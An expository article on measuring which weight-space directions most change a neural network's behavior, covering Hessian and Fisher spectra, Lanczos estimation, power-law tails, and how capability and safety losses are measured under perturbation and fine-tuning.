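# Measuring which weight-space directions change a neural network's behavior most

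## Directions in weight space and how behavior is measured along them

Training a neural network sets its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. A large language model has billions of them. Changing the weights afterwards, whether through further training, rounding to save memory or faulty hardware, also changes the network's behavior. The size of that effect depends heavily on which weights change together and in which direction. *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks* (Raghavan, Li and Thomson, 2020) gave an early demonstration with VGG-11, an image classifier that labeled 91% of its test images correctly. Random shifts of a fixed total size, applied to all the weights at once, left accuracy between 88% and 91%. A shift no larger than that, along a direction computed from the network itself, reduced accuracy to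 13%.

### Damage along a direction

A network's $n$ weights form a list $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$, which is a point in an $n$-dimensional space called weight space. A perturbation is a change $\Delta\theta$ added to that point. Its length, or norm, is $\|\Delta\theta\| = \sqrt{\Delta\theta_1^2 + \dots + \Delta\theta_n^2}$, and its direction $v$ is the same list of changes scaled to length 1, so $\Delta\theta = r v$, where $r$ is the length. Moving along a direction usually changes every weight, some up and some down, in fixed proportions. A perturbation can be long even when each weight changes only slightly. In a model with seven billion weights, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight has a length of about 335.

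An edit's length alone is a poor guide to how much damage it does. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared several edits meant to remove cybersecurity knowledge from the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One edit of length 26 lowered accuracy on a test of that knowledge from 58.3% to 47.9%. Another, nearly 18 times as long, lowered it only to 51.5%.

Calculus gives a way to predict the damage from the direction. Let $L(\theta)$ be a loss, a number that is low when the network does well. Its gradient $g$ is the list of its slopes, one per weight. For a short step, the second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss by a constant, a slope term and a curvature term:

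$$L(\theta + r v) \approx L(\theta) + r\, g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2} r^2\, v^\top M v$$

Here the curvature matrix $M$ is the Hessian, the $n \times n$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If we instead measure how far the network's output distribution moves, the Fisher information matrix replaces the Hessian. Training pushes the gradient toward zero, so near the trained weights the slope term is small and the damage is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} r^2\, v^\top M v$, where $r$ is the length of the weight change and $v^\top M v$ is the directional curvature.

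Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that pre-training stops where the slopes are small but before the model reaches a true minimum. Training also flattens only the loss it minimizes, so for some other behavior the slope term may well be larger than the quadratic term. The expansion drops cubic and higher terms, so it can fail for long steps.

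The matrix $M$ has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$. It multiplies each one by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which is the directional curvature along $v_i$. Any other direction is a mixture $v = \sum_i c_i v_i$, with curvature $\sum_i c_i^2 \lambda_i$. The squares $c_i^2$ add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. Raghavan and colleagues derived the same sum for the squared change in a network's outputs, and they built the perturbation that wrecked VGG-11 from eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

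An example with two weights makes this concrete. Take a model that predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and train it on two cases: inputs $(1, 1)$ with the right answer 10, and inputs $(0.1, -0.1)$ with the right answer 0. The summed squared error is

$$L = (w_1 + w_2 - 10)^2 + 0.01\,(w_1 - w_2)^2$$

and training ends at $(5, 5)$, where the loss is zero. Now take a step of length 1 that raises both weights by 0.71. Their sum is off by 1.41, and the loss rises to 2. Take instead a step of length 1 that raises one weight by 0.71 and lowers the other by the same amount. The sum is still 10, and the loss rises to 0.02. Each weight has moved equally far in both cases, yet the damage differs by a factor of 100. The eigenvalues are 4 and 0.04, and half of each is the damage above. Moving $w_1$ alone by 1 costs 1.01, midway between, because that step splits evenly between the two eigenvectors.

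### Why random steps mostly miss

A random step has a fair chance of pointing in a bad direction in two dimensions, but almost none in billions of dimensions if the bad directions are few. A random direction can be drawn by dividing a list of $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers by its Euclidean norm. The squared coordinates then add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/n$, so any $d$ of them add up to $d/n$ on average. Rotating the axes leaves the distribution unchanged, so the average share of the squared length that lies in any fixed $d$-dimensional subspace is also $d/n$, including a subspace spanned by $d$ eigenvectors. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002) give this argument in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, along with a bound on how far the share strays from its average.

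Suppose that 100 directions matter in a model with seven billion weights. Then

$$\frac{d}{n} = \frac{100}{7 \times 10^9} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

of a random step's squared length falls among them. The square root of that, about 0.00012, is the share of its length. By Dasgupta and Gupta's bound, the chance that the squared share is even twice its average is below one in four million. A random step would have to be about 8,400 times as long as a step aimed straight into the subspace to travel equally far inside it.

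The other 6,999,999,900 directions still contribute to the damage from a random step. M. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show that the expected damage from a random step of length $r$ is $\tfrac{r^2}{2n}$ times the sum of all the eigenvalues, to second order. The expected damage is therefore proportional to the average curvature. If the billions of tiny eigenvalues have a larger sum than the 100 large ones, they account for most of the expected damage from random noise.

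### What counts as a change in behavior

So far, "damage" has meant a rise in some loss. Researchers who perturb language models measure damage with at least three quantities, and which one they choose changes the shape of the result.

The smoothest quantity is the log-likelihood loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a reference answer. A divergence compares the perturbed model's output probabilities with the original model's, without using a reference answer. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the original model's probabilities to the perturbed model's, weighted by the original model's probabilities. KL is zero at the original weights and never negative, so its slope there is zero however the model was trained. The crudest quantity is a benchmark score, which counts each answer as right or wrong.

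In this example, a model answers a question with two possible answers as its weights move step by step along one direction. The margin is the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's. It starts at 1.8 and falls by 0.5 per step. The model always gives the more probable answer.

| Step length | Margin | Probability of right answer | Log-likelihood loss | KL from original | Score |
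|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.017 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.076 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.189 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.361 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.7 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.596 | 0 |

Between steps 3 and 4, the probability falls by about as much as before, but it crosses one half, so the score goes from 1 to 0.

A benchmark's score drops more gradually than the score on a single question, because it averages over many questions with different margins. Long answers make the drop steeper again. If an answer counts only when all $L$ of its tokens (word pieces) are right, and each is right with probability $p$ independently, the expected score is about $p^L$. For 20 tokens, lowering $p$ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the score from 82% to 36%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) described this effect for models of growing size in *Are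 Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, and the same arithmetic applies to perturbed weights.

Chen, Wei and colleagues saw both shapes in Qwen2.5-7B when they added increasing amounts of random noise to its weights. Its coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.83 at a noise scale of 0.0025, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Its mathematics score did not change at noise scales up to 0.0015, and they call such a flat region a basin. On a likelihood-based benchmark, the same model gave a smooth curve with no flat region. They argue that basins are more than a thresholding effect, because within a basin the model often rewords its solution and still reaches the right final answer, even when it always picks the most probable token. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the noise never changes which token is most probable. But grading only the final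 answer also applies a threshold, which would produce some flatness by itself.

A smooth measure does not always give a smooth curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that during pre-training, performance on the multiple-choice test MMLU turns upward at a certain loss level, even when measured by the probability of the correct choice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), training runs on addition that differed only in random seed still fell into separate clusters under a continuous error measure. Both results concern training rather than perturbation, but they are a good reason to plot a smooth measure next to the score instead of assuming its shape.

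One measure can be converted into another within limits. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or noise-perturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals, counting how often the most probable next token changed. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the step and the margins shift in proportion to it, as in the table, so halving a step cuts KL to about a quarter but the number of changed tokens only to about half. Total variation, a divergence equal to half the summed absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, nearly equaled the share of changed tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general, and the match may not hold there.

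A changed answer can also be an improvement. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed models with nearly the original accuracy had changed many answers from right to wrong and many others from wrong to right. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, expressed this as an identity. The score changes by $\text{vol}\,(2f - 1)/N$, where $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{vol}$ is the number that change between right and wrong, and $f$ is the fraction of those changes that are improvements. If 60 of 1,000 answers change, the score stays the same when 30 of them improve and drops by two percentage points when only 20 do.

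KL tracks how many changes occur much better than whether they help or hurt on balance. Nikolić and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.72 between KL and the overall benchmark score across 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with weights rounded to fewer bits, but the correlation was zero among the 17 copies closest to the original. Felicio found that two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL on a set of mathematics problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens, yet one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. A model changes quickly along a direction with high KL curvature, but it does not necessarily get worse quickly.

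### Capability loss, safety loss and failure on new data

Capability loss is a fall in performance on tasks the model could do before the perturbation, such as mathematics or coding. Safety loss is a rise in unsafe behavior, especially compliance with harmful requests that the model used to refuse. The usual measure of safety loss is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests to which the model gives an unsafe answer. The name comes from research on deliberate attacks, but ASR can also be measured without an attack. Like a benchmark score, ASR is thresholded. M. Springer and colleagues instead use the log-likelihood of ideal answers in their theory and a judge model's harmfulness grades from 1 to 5 in their experiments. A claim that safety is more fragile than capability means little if one is measured in ASR and the other in KL.

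Many researchers took up this subject because models can become less safe without any attack, through benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data that contains no harmful content. An early paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), tested this with two public sets of instructions and answers. It removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly so that the remaining data would resemble a fine-tuning set assembled without any thought for safety. In later experiments by M. Springer and colleagues on two small chat models, every fine-tuning set raised the harmfulness grade, including ordinary mathematics problems and dialogue summaries, though by very different amounts.

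That is hard to reconcile with the $d/n$ calculation, which implies that fine-tuning should do negligible damage if safety depends on a few directions and the weights move in a random one. M. Springer and colleagues use the random step as their null model for this reason and conclude that real fine-tuning steps are far from random.

The third kind of failure is a failure of out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, which is performance on data from a different distribution than the training data. The weights stay fixed and the data change. If training in the two-weight model had stopped at $(7, 3)$ instead of $(5, 5)$, the training loss would be only 0.16. But on a new kind of case, with inputs $(1, -1)$ and correct answer 0, the model would predict 4, for a squared error of 16. The loss on this case has curvature 4 when the weights move oppositely and zero when they move together, the reverse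 of the ranking on the training data.

Chen, Wei and colleagues note that a small change to a network's input can have the same effect on its first layer as a small change to that layer's weights, so tolerance of one implies some tolerance of the other. But the equivalent weight change can differ from input to input. To match a shift in a whole dataset, a single weight change would need to have the same effect as the shift on every input at once, and often no such weight change exists.

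Each curvature matrix is thus specific to a behavior and a dataset. A single network has one matrix for each capability, one for its safety behavior and one for any new data distribution, all on the same weight space. Whether these matrices share one geometry depends on how closely their high-curvature directions coincide. An overlap thousands of times above chance could still be too small to matter, because for two unrelated 100-dimensional subspaces in seven billion dimensions, a direction in one has on average only $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ of its squared length in the other. Even a large overlap would not be enough for OOD failure, which would also require the trained weights to be away from the new data's optimum along one of the shared directions, as $(7, 3)$ is.

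## The Hessian and the spectrum of its eigenvalues

The spectrum of the Hessian $H$ is the list of its eigenvalues in order of size. Near the trained weights, the largest eigenvalue determines the most that a short step of a given length can increase the loss. The sum of the eigenvalues, called the trace, determines the expected increase from random noise in the weights.

For a model with seven billion weights, $H$ has $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. At four bytes each, they would take up about 200 million terabytes, so researchers estimate the spectrum without constructing the full matrix.

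### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the remainder

The weights determine the network's outputs $f$, and the outputs determine the loss $\ell(f)$. Differentiating twice with the chain rule therefore gives two terms, each averaged over the data:

$$H = \underbrace{J^\top \left(\nabla_f^2 \ell\right) J}_{\text{Gauss-Newton matrix } G} + \underbrace{\sum_a \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_a}\, \nabla_\theta^2 f_a}_{\text{remainder}}$$

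Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. $G$ is the Hessian that the loss would have if the outputs were linear in the weights. It has no negative eigenvalues for squared error or for the log-likelihood loss. The remainder contains the curvature of each output as a function of the weights, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For the log-likelihood loss, this derivative is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct one (0 or 1). The remainder is therefore zero if the model fits every example perfectly, which a language model cannot do because text is not fully predictable.

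A simple example is a network with two weights, both equal to 1, that outputs their product, $f = w_1 w_2$. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer. For any $y$, $G$ has eigenvalue 2 in the direction where the weights move together and 0 in the direction where they move oppositely. If $y = 1$, the fit is perfect and $H = G$. If $y = 0$, the remainder $H - G$ adds 1 to the first eigenvalue and subtracts 1 from the second, so $H$ has eigenvalues 3 and −1. The negative eigenvalue means that moving the weights oppositely can reduce the loss. For example, raising one weight to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 changes the product from 1 to 0.99, which is closer to the correct answer of 0.

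### Studying a matrix too large to store

The basic tool is the Hessian-vector product $Hv$, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$. Barak Pearlmutter published an exact method in 1994: compute the gradient, take its dot product with $v$, and differentiate the resulting number again. In large language models this often fails for a mundane reason. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, point out that fast attention code usually lacks second derivatives. The alternative is to compute the ordinary gradient at two nearby points:

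$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

A large $\varepsilon$ lets higher derivatives affect the result, and a small one magnifies rounding errors. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tried several values on a language model with 160 million weights. They found clear outlying eigenvalues for $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and at $10^{-2}$, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

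One product is enough to measure the directional curvature $v^\top H v$ along any chosen direction. To find the spectrum, researchers chain many products together with the Lanczos algorithm:

1. Draw a random unit vector $q_1$ and compute $Hq_1$. Its dot product with $q_1$, called $\alpha_1$, is the curvature along $q_1$.
2. Subtract $\alpha_1 q_1$ from $Hq_1$. What is left is perpendicular to $q_1$. Record its length as $\beta_1$ and scale it to length 1 to get $q_2$.
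3. Repeat from $q_2$, now subtracting the parts along both $q_2$ and $q_1$. In general, $\beta_k q_{k+1} = Hq_k - \alpha_k q_k - \beta_{k-1} q_{k-1}$.
4. After $m$ products, put the $\alpha$s on the diagonal of a small $m \times m$ matrix and the $\beta$s next to the diagonal, and compute its eigenvalues.

These $m$ numbers, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of $H$. As *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) notes, they converge first at the edges of the spectrum, so a modest $m$ is enough to find the largest eigenvalues but not to distinguish those clustered near zero.

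Stochastic Lanczos quadrature also estimates how many eigenvalues lie near each Ritz value. A random starting vector has on average $1/n$ of its squared length along each eigenvector, so the share along a group of eigenvectors estimates the group's share of the spectrum. The algorithm computes this share as a weight $\omega_k$, the squared first entry of the small matrix's $k$-th eigenvector, and $n\omega_k$ is the estimated count. Suppose a Hessian for 1,000 network weights has one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 of zero. Two steps recover both values exactly, and the $\omega_k$ for 100 averages 1/1,000, which gives a count of one. The estimate from a single random start can be far from one, but it is accurate for groups of thousands of eigenvalues because the random variation averages out.

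Rounding errors also make the vectors $q_k$ gradually stop being perpendicular, so the algorithm finds the same eigenvalues again, producing spurious copies called ghosts. Re-orthogonalization prevents this by subtracting from each new vector its components along all earlier ones, but it requires keeping all those vectors in memory, each with one entry per weight. Without re-orthogonalization, Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, saw several ghosts after only 25 iterations on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

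### The early picture: a bulk and a few outliers

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, examined networks small enough to compute the eigenvalues exactly. They found a bulk of eigenvalues around zero and a few large outliers well separated from it. The outliers depended on the data, and the bulk depended on the architecture. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same pattern in an image classifier with 28 million weights, with about as many outliers as classes. He separated the two terms of the Hessian and found that the outliers came from $G$ and most of the bulk came from the remainder, which was never negligible.

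Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, traced the match between outliers and classes to class averages. $G$ is built from the gradients of individual examples, and those gradients have a different mean for each class, so each class contributes one strong direction.

In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) found that more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues in their image classifiers were close to zero, as expected. But the outliers largely disappeared when the network used batch normalization, which rescales activations with statistics from the current batch. On ImageNet, a dataset their model could not fit perfectly, the negative eigenvalues added up to nearly as much as the positive ones (0.434 against 0.449 in absolute value). In one network without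 batch normalization, the eigenvalues in a small interval around zero were each tiny but so numerous that they made up almost half of the total absolute curvature.

A common explanation for the bulk is a counting argument. With one output per example, each example adds at most one direction to $G$, so a network with more weights than examples must have flat directions. Arjevani (2026), in a paper also titled *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, objects that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber weights, a case in which the counting argument doesn't predict flat directions. Arjevani derives the pattern from symmetry instead. If $k$ classes are interchangeable, then the $k-1$ independent directions that distinguish them must all have the same curvature. Real classes are not quite interchangeable, so this repeated eigenvalue splits into $k-1$ nearby outliers. Arjevani analyzes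 three-layer networks in detail and only sketches the extension to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

### The spectrum of a language model

A language model is also a classifier, with the entries in its vocabulary as classes, so by the old rule its Hessian should have thousands of outliers. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained transformers with 150 million weights (168 million including the layers that read and write tokens) on 3 billion tokens of web text, with batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. They then ran the Lanczos algorithm for 1,200 steps with full re-orthogonalization, which required storing about 750 gigabytes of vectors across 16 GPUs for one checkpoint. By their rule of thumb, $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest, so 1,200 steps resolve eigenvalues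 down to about 1.4 million times smaller than the largest.

In the runs with batches of 1 and 64, the spectrum had a head and a tail, with the break near rank 8,192, the size of the vocabulary. The head's eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each vocabulary entry. So the class-count rule seems to carry over, but with about eight thousand outliers rather than a few.

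The head was missing at a batch size of 1,024. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to the optimizer, Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's gradient size. This amounts to training with rescaled weights, so they measured curvature with respect to both the original and the rescaled weights. They argue that the rescaling can cancel the unembedding layer's high curvature when batches are large, but only partly cancels it when batches are small.

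Below the head, the eigenvalues followed a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is the eigenvalue's rank. The exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and 0.65 for the Hessian $H$. An eigenvalue ten times further down the ranking is thus about 9 times smaller for $G$ and 4.5 times smaller for $H$. Batch size and rescaling did not change the tail's shape, and the spectra hardly changed between the middle and the end of training. The tail's eigenvectors were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to each type's number of weights.

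*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) had already reported power laws for other trained networks. Papyan (2018) had fitted two power laws to the remainder term of an image classifier's Hessian. In terms of rank, their exponents are about 0.6 and 0.8.

The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues. In Adam's rescaled weights, they were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and much larger at 1,024, with eigenvectors almost entirely in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is nearly dead neurons, whose gradients are so close to zero that the rescaling divides by a very small number and greatly inflates the curvature. If so, these extreme values reflect Adam's rescaling more than how the model responds to a change in its actual weights.

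Rescaling does not account for all negative curvature. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated spectra for Llama-3-1B while training it to work with weights rounded to a few bits. Positive and negative eigenvalues were about equally common. At three bits, the share of eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 rose from 7% to 41% over 80,000 steps, still far below 99.99%. Any such percentage depends on how close to zero an eigenvalue must be to count.

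### What a power-law tail implies

The exponent of 0.96 is close to 1, so the eigenvalues are approximately $\lambda_i = c/i$. The first $k$ eigenvalues then add up to about $c(\ln k + 0.58)$. With $n$ weights, the first $\sqrt{n}$ directions and all the others each contribute about $\tfrac{c}{2}\ln n$ to the trace, because $\ln\sqrt{n}$ is half of $\ln n$. For 168 million weights, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 13,000, so about half of the trace comes from directions ranked below the 13,000th, each at least 13,000 times flatter than the sharpest direction.

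The table shows the same calculation for the measured exponents, assuming a single power law holds from the first eigenvalue to the last. The calculation for the exponent of 0.65 includes only positive eigenvalues.

| Exponent | Share of trace in the top 100 directions | Share beyond rank 13,000 | Largest eigenvalue relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 49% | 8.6 million times |
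| 0.96 | 20% | 58% | 5.8 million times |
| 0.65 | 0.6% | 96% | 78,000 times |

The description "a few sharp directions and the rest flat" is therefore good for finding the worst direction, which does thousands to millions of times the average damage, but poor for estimating the damage from random noise. In a seven-billion-weight model with $\lambda_i = c/i$, the 100 sharpest directions would account for about 22% of the expected damage from a random step, and the billions of flatter ones for the rest.

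The real spectrum differs from this idealization at both ends. If the largest eigenvalues rise above the tail's trend, the sharp directions hold more of the total. The power law has been measured only to about rank ten million and is extrapolated beyond that. But even if every eigenvalue beyond that rank were zero, the share of the total beyond rank 13,000 would fall only from 49% to 40% for an exponent of 1. Ghorbani and colleagues measured a share close to half in a much smaller image classifier, which supports the same conclusion.

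The tail also matters for training. Meterez and colleagues used the quadratic approximation to estimate how much training could still reduce the loss along the $i$-th eigenvector. For the Gauss-Newton matrix in Adam's rescaled weights, this amount fell only as about $i^{-0.1}$ to $i^{-0.2}$ in the part of the tail they could resolve. Because the decline is so slow, most of the remaining improvement must be spread over a huge number of fairly flat directions.

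### Larger models, coarser measurements

Estimates exist for much larger models, but they cannot show this kind of structure. Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text in sequences of 64 tokens. They ran ten Lanczos iterations without re-orthogonalization because the model was too big for them to store all the Lanczos vectors. The estimated spectrum includes extremely large negative eigenvalues. They call the plot only indicative because they do not know what data OpenAI trained on.

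Ten iterations produce ten Ritz values, which by the $1/m^2$ rule resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest. That model's spectrum could have a vocabulary-sized head or a power-law tail that the estimate would not show. Such a short run can still give the approximate size and sign of the most extreme eigenvalues, since those converge first.

Granziol's earlier estimate for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, also from ten iterations, gave a most negative value of about −82,000. Its weight of $2.3 \times 10^{-11}$ corresponds to between one and two eigenvalues. The next value, about −81,000, is close enough that it could be a ghost. If the estimate of −82,000 is accurate, it also shows how short the range of the quadratic approximation can be. With a starting loss of 3, the approximation gives a negative loss after a step of length 0.009 along that eigenvector, which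 is impossible for a log-likelihood loss. By comparison, the noise in the previous section's seven-billion-weight example had a length of about 335.

The eigenvalues also depend on the data used to estimate them. Granziol found that the large negative eigenvalues for Pythia-12B, whose training data are public, disappeared when the estimate used more of those data. On a different dataset, they persisted even with more data. This makes sense if training removes most of the directions that would quickly lower the training loss, but not those that would lower the loss on other data.

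Another open question is whether the layers can be studied one at a time, as many compression and optimization methods assume. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, proved that in very simple networks at random initialization, the Hessian separates into independent blocks as the number of classes grows. This suggests that layers might separate in models with large vocabularies, but Granziol and Juarev found only weak separation in a trained 0.6-billion-parameter model. Treating each of its 28 layers as a block, they computed $Hv$ for a random $v$ with and without the interactions between layers. The two results differed by 94% of the full product's length and had a cosine similarity of 0.31, compared with about 98% and 0.19 for a matrix with no block structure.

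### How far the quadratic approximation holds

Meterez and colleagues also tested the approximation directly. At regular points in training, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation around the current weights, using $G$ as the curvature matrix, and continued training on this approximation. They then evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss. The table shows how long the predicted drop in loss stayed within 10% of the actual drop, as a percentage of the training run. Each test stopped after 10% of the run, so no entry can be higher than that.

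| Batch size | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

The approximation fails almost immediately early in training, but near the end it can hold for 300 million tokens. Linearizing only the network and keeping the exact loss function made the agreement from the 70% mark last longer, for 3.5% to 7.7% of training. So a good part of the error at that stage came from simplifying the loss function, not the network.

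Some of the approximation's late success probably comes from smaller steps, because the learning rate, which sets the step size, had by then fallen toward a tenth of its peak. In runs with a constant learning rate, the approximation tracked the real loss very poorly. The test also followed the path that training takes, so it doesn't show that the approximation holds for a step of the same length in the worst direction.

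Using $G$ instead of $H$ was essential because $H$ has negative eigenvalues. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied the approximation with the full Hessian in language models of up to 787 million parameters. Each gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$. This factor is above 1 when $\lambda$ is negative, so the approximated training run diverges at any learning rate. This happened in every language model they trained, while real training stayed stable. Higher-order terms must therefore bend the loss back up along those directions.

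The same factor limits positive curvature. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the factor drops below −1, and the weights swing back and forth across the valley in ever larger jumps. When each training step uses the full dataset, the largest eigenvalue typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. Kalra and colleagues found this rise in language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They searched for the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss, which let them avoid computing eigenvalues.

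Researchers disagree about how general the edge of stability is. Cai and colleagues found that it was common but vanished when the learning rate or batch size was small enough. Meterez and colleagues found that all their runs, including those with a batch size of 1, were within a factor of two of instability. They argue that Cai and colleagues' simulations, which ran for 50 steps or fewer, were too short to detect the instability at small batch sizes.

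The highest curvature in a trained network depends partly on the learning rate as well as the task. With Adam, the limit that the learning rate places on curvature applies to the rescaled weights, so its link to curvature in the original weights is looser. When the learning rate falls at the end of training, the curvature starts to grow again. Two models trained on the same data with different learning-rate schedules could therefore differ in how much damage weight changes along their worst directions cause.

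## Fisher information and the sensitivity of a model's outputs

The Hessian measures how a loss responds when the weights move, so computing it requires a correct answer for every example. Many behaviors have no single correct answer. For instance, a model can decline a harmful request in many different ways. The Fisher information matrix $F$ doesn't require correct answers, because it measures how much the perturbed model's outputs differ from the original model's.

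### Deriving the matrix from the divergence

Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y \mid x)$ over answers sampled from the original model. Expanding the second logarithm to second order gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -\Delta\theta^\top\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p] - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 \log p]\, \Delta\theta$$

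The first term is zero, because the KL divergence has no slope at the original weights. The probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so the second derivatives of $p$ add up to zero. Because $\nabla^2 \log p = \nabla^2 p / p - \nabla \log p\, \nabla \log p^\top$, only the last part survives the averaging:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top \right]$$

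The directional curvature $v^\top F v$ is therefore the mean squared slope of the answers' log-probabilities along $v$. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) notes that swapping the two models in the KL divergence leaves the second-order term unchanged, so which model comes first matters only for longer steps.

The two-answer question from the first section provides a check. The right answer had probability $p = 0.86$, and the margin fell by 0.5 per step, so the Fisher curvature per squared step is $p(1-p) \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.030$. Half the curvature times the squared number of steps predicts a KL of 0.015 after one step, 0.061 after two and 0.38 after five. The actual values were 0.017, 0.076 and 0.60. The predictions are too low because the model becomes less certain along the way, which increases $p(1-p)$.

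### Its relation to the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian

By the chain rule, $F$ is the average of $J^\top F_{\text{out}} J$, where $J$ is the matrix of output derivatives from the previous section and $F_{\text{out}}$ is a small Fisher matrix for the outputs alone. A language model's outputs are logits, one score per vocabulary entry, which softmax converts into probabilities $p$. For these outputs, $F_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which is also the second derivative of the log-likelihood loss with respect to the logits, whichever answer is correct. So $F$ equals the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. Martens proves this equality for a general class of output distributions, which also covers squared error if we treat the prediction as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance. The slowly declining spectrum that Meterez and colleagues measured for $G$ on web text is therefore also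 the spectrum of $F$.

Both $F$ and the Hessian average the second derivatives of the log-likelihood loss, but the Hessian uses the answers in the data, while $F$ uses answers sampled from the model. The difference between them is the remainder term from the previous section, which produced the negative eigenvalue in the $w_1 w_2$ example. $F$ has no negative eigenvalues because it measures how much the outputs change, not whether the change is an improvement.

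A product $Fv$ takes about as much computation as a Hessian-vector product. Martens computes $Jv$ in a modified forward pass, multiplies it by $F_{\text{out}}$, and backpropagates the result as in ordinary training. The Lanczos algorithm can then use these products as before.

### One matrix per behavior

Computing $F$ requires only prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which behavior's sensitivity it measures. M. Springer and colleagues define a separate Fisher matrix for each skill by averaging over that skill's prompts, which for safety are prompts such as harmful requests.

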